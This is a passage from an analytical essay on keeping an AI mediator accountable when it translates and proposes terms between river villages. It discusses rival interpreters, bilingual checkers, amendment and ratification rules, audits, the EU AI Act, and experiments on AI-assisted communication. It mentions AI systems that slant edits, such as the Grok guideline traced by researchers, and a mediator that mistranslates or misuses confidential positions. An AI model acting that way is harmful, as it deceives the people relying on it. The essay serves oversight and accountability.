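The global aggregator's two scores always add up to 1, because giving more weight to one group means giving less to the other on both subjects. Local aggregators do not have this trade-off. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, local aggregators improve learning on every subject, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

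A global aggregator that updates quickly has a further problem, because it learns from views it has just shaped. Above a certain speed, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of networks studied.

These results apply only partly to the river, because people in the model also talk to each other directly. Each local aggregator in the model learns only from people who know the subject, and somebody on the river would have to decide who those people are. Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition between several global aggregators to future research, so the model doesn't show whether two general mediators would be better than one.

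Specialisation does not make the villages less dependent either. If only one system handles messages about floods, all 45 pairs still depend on it whenever they discuss floods. But if different companies ran the systems, no single company would see the whole negotiation, which would limit what any of them could do with the villages' secrets.

### An interpreter for each side

In talks between two governments, each side usually brings its own interpreter, who translates that side's words while the other side's interpreter listens. Neither interpreter has to be neutral, because the other's job includes noticing distortions. The Spanish law of 1537 similarly let an indigenous witness bring an acquaintance to check the court's interpreter.

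A second interpreter offers protection but is also another person who knows what was said, and leaders sometimes go without one. For some of his talks with Leonid Brezhnev, President Nixon used only the Soviet interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, apparently because he worried more about leaks from his own State Department.

This arrangement would be expensive with human interpreters, because the villages on the river would need 90 of them, two for each pair of villages. AI makes it much cheaper. A patient who distrusts a hospital's interpreting system can already run a translation app on a phone during the consultation. But if the app and the hospital's system use the same model, they will miss many of the same mistakes. The arrangement also helps speakers of poorly supported languages least, because their own interpreter may be too inaccurate to catch anyone else's errors.

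### People who speak both languages

Villagers who learn their neighbours' languages can check the machine's translations without sharing its training data. If each of the nine pairs of neighbouring villages along the river can talk directly, those pairs no longer need the mediator. The eight pairs with one village between them have two equally short routes, one through that village and one through the mediator, so the mediator scores half a point for each. It keeps the full point for the other 28 pairs, and its betweenness falls from 45 to 32.

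By this measure, adding nine direct links reduces dependence on the mediator less than adding a second mediator does. But betweenness counts only the shortest paths, and the links also let every village reach every other without the mediator, by passing messages along the river. If each of the nine steps between the headwaters and the river's mouth distorts 5% of passages, a passage sent the whole way has a 63% chance of arriving intact. That makes the river route a poor way to negotiate a treaty, but it is good enough for checking whether an offer came with a condition.

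The main drawback is that the villagers, like the young Venetians in Istanbul, would need years to learn a language well. A good machine translator also gives people less reason to make the effort, so the villages would probably have to pay for lessons and hold regular meetings without the machine. Hostile villages may refuse to meet at all.

Bilingual people can become powerful brokers themselves, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny could hire the only trader able to check its work. Several bilingual people in each village would protect against this better than a single very good one.

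### Keeping translation separate from advice

If no alternative is available, the villages can still limit what the mediator decides. Courts have long tried to do this with interpreters. *Evolving Views of the Court Interpreter's Role* (Mikkelson, 2008) quotes an American model code that requires a complete interpretation "without altering, omitting, or adding anything" and without explanation. Interpreters also may not give advice. Lawyers and judges defined the role this way because the wording of a question or an answer can decide a case.

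The rule fails when people take it too literally. The same code warns against word-for-word interpreting that distorts the meaning, but according to Mikkelson, many judges who speak only one language overlook this and ask for a "verbatim" translation. In one case, an interpreter translated a word from an African language literally, as "arrow", when the speaker meant "gun", and the court wrongly acquitted the defendant.

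Some scholars would rather give interpreters more freedom. Barsky argued in 1996 that they should ask their own questions and help people present their claims better. Fenton replied that interpreters would then seem to be helping decide the case, and found in a survey that the interpreters themselves wanted to be as unobtrusive as possible.

A sensible compromise is to let interpreters raise problems with the interpreting but not comment on the case. Mikkelson cites an American professional association's code, under which court interpreters should inform the court if they are tired, cannot hear or don't know the terminology. Under this rule, the translator on the river could ask the lower village whether it meant "visit" or "raid", but could not advise it to drop the threat.

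Having one company translate and another propose terms removes one source of power. The translator has no draft of its own to promote, and the company that writes the drafts cannot mistranslate the objections to them. The villages would still depend on the translator, however. Mikkelson notes that defendants and witnesses tend to become dependent on the interpreter, who is their only link to everyone else in the proceedings.

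But the separation means the company proposing terms knows less. In the trading simulations by Erdogan and colleagues, mediators did worse when they had less information, and a company that sees only formal submissions may miss a trade that would help both sides. The separation is also useless if the same people own both companies.

### Amending and approving the terms

In the reservoir example, the mediator could get the villages to release 80% of the water because they could only accept its proposal or keep the present 20%. If any village may add an option, one of them can propose 50%, which three of the five prefer to 80%. Voting on more options need not take long, since each village can rank them all on a single ballot. The villages would still depend on the mediator to translate the options they add. If the options differ in several ways, there may always be another one that a majority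 prefers, so the villages also need a rule for when to stop adding them.

Ratification, in which each village separately approves or rejects the final text, can also restrain the mediator. How much it does so depends on how many villages have to approve:

| Villages that must approve | Highest share the mediator can get |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 80% |
| 4 of 5 | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 20% (no change) |

The village that wants to release 30% will accept nothing above 40%, and the village that wants 10% will accept no increase. If four villages must approve, they therefore can't agree on the 50% that would win under open amendment. Requiring more approvals takes power from the mediator but gives it to whoever prefers the current arrangement.

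Separate approval also fails if the two sides approve different texts. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Amharic version allowed Emperor Menelik to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, but the Italian version required him to. Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate on that basis. Menelik renounced the treaty, and Ethiopia defeated Italy in the war that followed.

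Treaties written in several languages now often specify which version prevails. If they don't, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to presume that all the authentic versions mean the same thing and to look for the reading that best reconciles them. Courts can apply these rules after a dispute begins, but the villages would do better to have someone other than the mediator compare the versions before anyone signs.

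### Records, published instructions and audits

The villages already have much of the evidence needed to prove a mistranslation. The sender has the original message and the recipient has the translation, so they only need to keep both and find someone who can read them. American courts often keep less evidence, because the official transcript usually contains only the interpreter's English. Without a recording of what a witness said, an error is very hard to prove on appeal.

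Only the company has the full record of the summaries and proposals, including the drafts it discarded. The villages could require it to deposit copies with someone else every day, so that it cannot rewrite them later. But anyone who got hold of the archive could read the whole negotiation. Deleting the villages' confidential minimums after they sign would reduce this danger, but it would also destroy any evidence that the mediator had misused those minimums, so an auditor should check for misuse first.

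Publishing the mediator's instructions mainly helps people who can test them. X published the instructions for Grok's "Explain this post" feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace a slant on abortion to one guideline. Someone who only read that guideline would not have suspected the slant, because it doesn't mention abortion.

An outside auditor can test the live service, but if the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can replace one who reports too many problems. The villages should appoint the auditor themselves and share the cost. Ten villages that can only organise through the company they want to inspect would find this hard, so they should agree on an auditor before they come to rely on the service.

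### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules mostly require companies to disclose that AI is involved, and they barely cover whether the AI treats people fairly.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines on the transparency rules list automated translation tools among the systems that don't interact directly with people, so the duty doesn't cover them. It also doesn't apply when a person passes on text that an AI helped to write, as when a customer service worker uses an AI tool to answer a question. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

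On this reading, a company that only translated for the villages would not have to tell them that it used AI, but a system that questioned villagers and discussed terms with them would have to identify itself as AI. The Commission adds that AI agents that negotiate must also disclose whom they act for. This disclosure is useful if the headwater village sends an AI to bargain on its behalf, but less useful for a mediator that claims to act for everyone.

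A separate rule requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts systems that do not substantially change the meaning of what people put in. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exceptions in the guidelines include AI-generated translations. But the villages cannot tell whether a translation has changed the meaning. Summaries seem less likely to be exempt, because the Commission exempts internal tools that extract and organise data only if they don't summarise it.

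Tsirtsis and colleagues find larger gaps in the rest of the law. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date, but their main criticisms concern what the rules cover:

- **Documentation:** Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them. It is unclear whether they have to test for a tendency to push people's texts in one direction, or disclose it.
- **Systemic risk:** Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that slanted edits are unlikely to qualify.
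- **Elections:** The Act treats systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence votes. A writing or translation tool that does so by accident falls outside this category.
- **Online platforms:** The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It's unclear whether slanted edits count as one of the risks they must address.

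The platform rules would not help the river villages anyway. They apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users, so they can leave out a company that a few thousand people depend on because they have no other channel.

Even where the rules apply, Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU will enforce them firmly against large American companies. They cite a report that all the platforms had withdrawn from a commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data.

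Some researchers suggest that a general duty to label AI-generated text might make readers more critical, but they want more studies first. In the shopping experiment, labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

Other laws may cover deliberate deception better. The Commission points out that EU consumer law already prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics. A company that promised faithful translation and secretly removed conditions could break that law, at least if its customers were individual consumers. Villages that buy the service collectively might have to rely on their contract, or on fiduciary duties where a court recognises them.

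### Bringing people with different views together

A mediator can also help people deal with each other more directly, depending on what its designers ask it to do. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested two kinds of assistance on 557 Americans who discussed controversial political topics online. In each session, people talked in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

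A third of the sessions had no AI. In the others, GPT-4o suggested messages, which people could send, edit or ignore. Individual assistance was based only on the user's own opinion, which GPT-4o was instructed to reinforce even if it was divisive. Relational assistance was also based on the other members' opinions, and was meant to acknowledge their points and find common ground.

Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, from −1 to 1. With relational assistance, segregation fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significant reduction compared with sessions without AI. Individual assistance made no significant difference to segregation, but it widened the average gap in opinion between groups.

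Only 6.4% of people changed their stated opinion at any point. The groups became more mixed because people made different choices about whom to talk to. Without AI, people wrote less positive messages the more their group disagreed with them. With relational assistance this hardly happened, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more diverse in the next round. The link between tone and group choice is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control tone directly.

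A later test with another 154 people replaced the suggested messages with on-screen advice to acknowledge others and look for common ground. People wrote slightly more positive messages, but the groups did not become more mixed, which suggests that advice alone is not enough. However, the researchers ran this test almost a year after the main experiment and did not randomly assign people between the two.

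The experiment shows that an AI can bring people with different views into contact, but not that they then need the AI less. Nobody withdrew the assistance to see whether the groups stayed mixed. In the relational sessions, the AI wrote 37% of the messages, and people sent nearly all the suggestions they used without editing them. They also wrote fewer messages themselves than people without AI did.

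Another drawback of relational assistance is that the system has to know what the other side thinks to adapt messages to it. The villages would be giving the company more information in return for friendlier conversations. Unlike the participants, the villages also couldn't leave a bad neighbour for a better group.

### Letting people correct the translation

People who know a little of the other language can take back some control over their own words. In *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025) studied 45 pairs, each with a recent Chinese immigrant to the United States and an American whose only native language was English. Each pair chatted by text for 30 minutes about where an imaginary immigrant family should live. The immigrant knew about the family, and the American knew about the houses.

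The immigrants wrote in Mandarin and saw an English translation before sending it. One group could only label the translation good or bad, and their partners saw the label. A second group could edit the English, and a third could edit it with two alternative wordings from a language model to help. Afterwards, both partners ranked five considerations, such as cost and schools, by importance to the family.

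| | Labels | Editing | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' sense of control (1–7) | 4.34 | 5.95 | 6.13 |
| Separate points raised per conversation | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Match between the partners' rankings (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Editing gave the immigrants a greater sense of control and led the pairs to raise more points, but the partners' understandings of the family's priorities ended up less similar. The Americans noticed no difference in how much control their partners had. Xiao and colleagues suspect that editing in a second language took attention away from the conversation.

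The immigrants who could edit also added fewer follow-up remarks to each point, which fits that explanation. But the paper's averages for whole pairs contradict its description of them, so the evidence on this is mixed. No group had plain translation without labels, so the study can't show that labels are better than nothing. The translation model was also small, and people would have less to correct with a better one.

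Xiao and colleagues suggest that future systems encourage people to edit only where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. The villagers on the river might edit final offers, deadlines and threats, and leave greetings to the machine.

None of this helps villagers who know nothing of the other language, but labelling requires less knowledge than editing. People usually learn to recognise words before they can use them. After some lessons, a villager near the river's mouth might not be able to write a proper letter to the headwaters, but could see that the machine had used "march on" instead of "visit". If the villager marked that word, the headwater village would know to ask what its neighbour meant before posting guards at the sluice.
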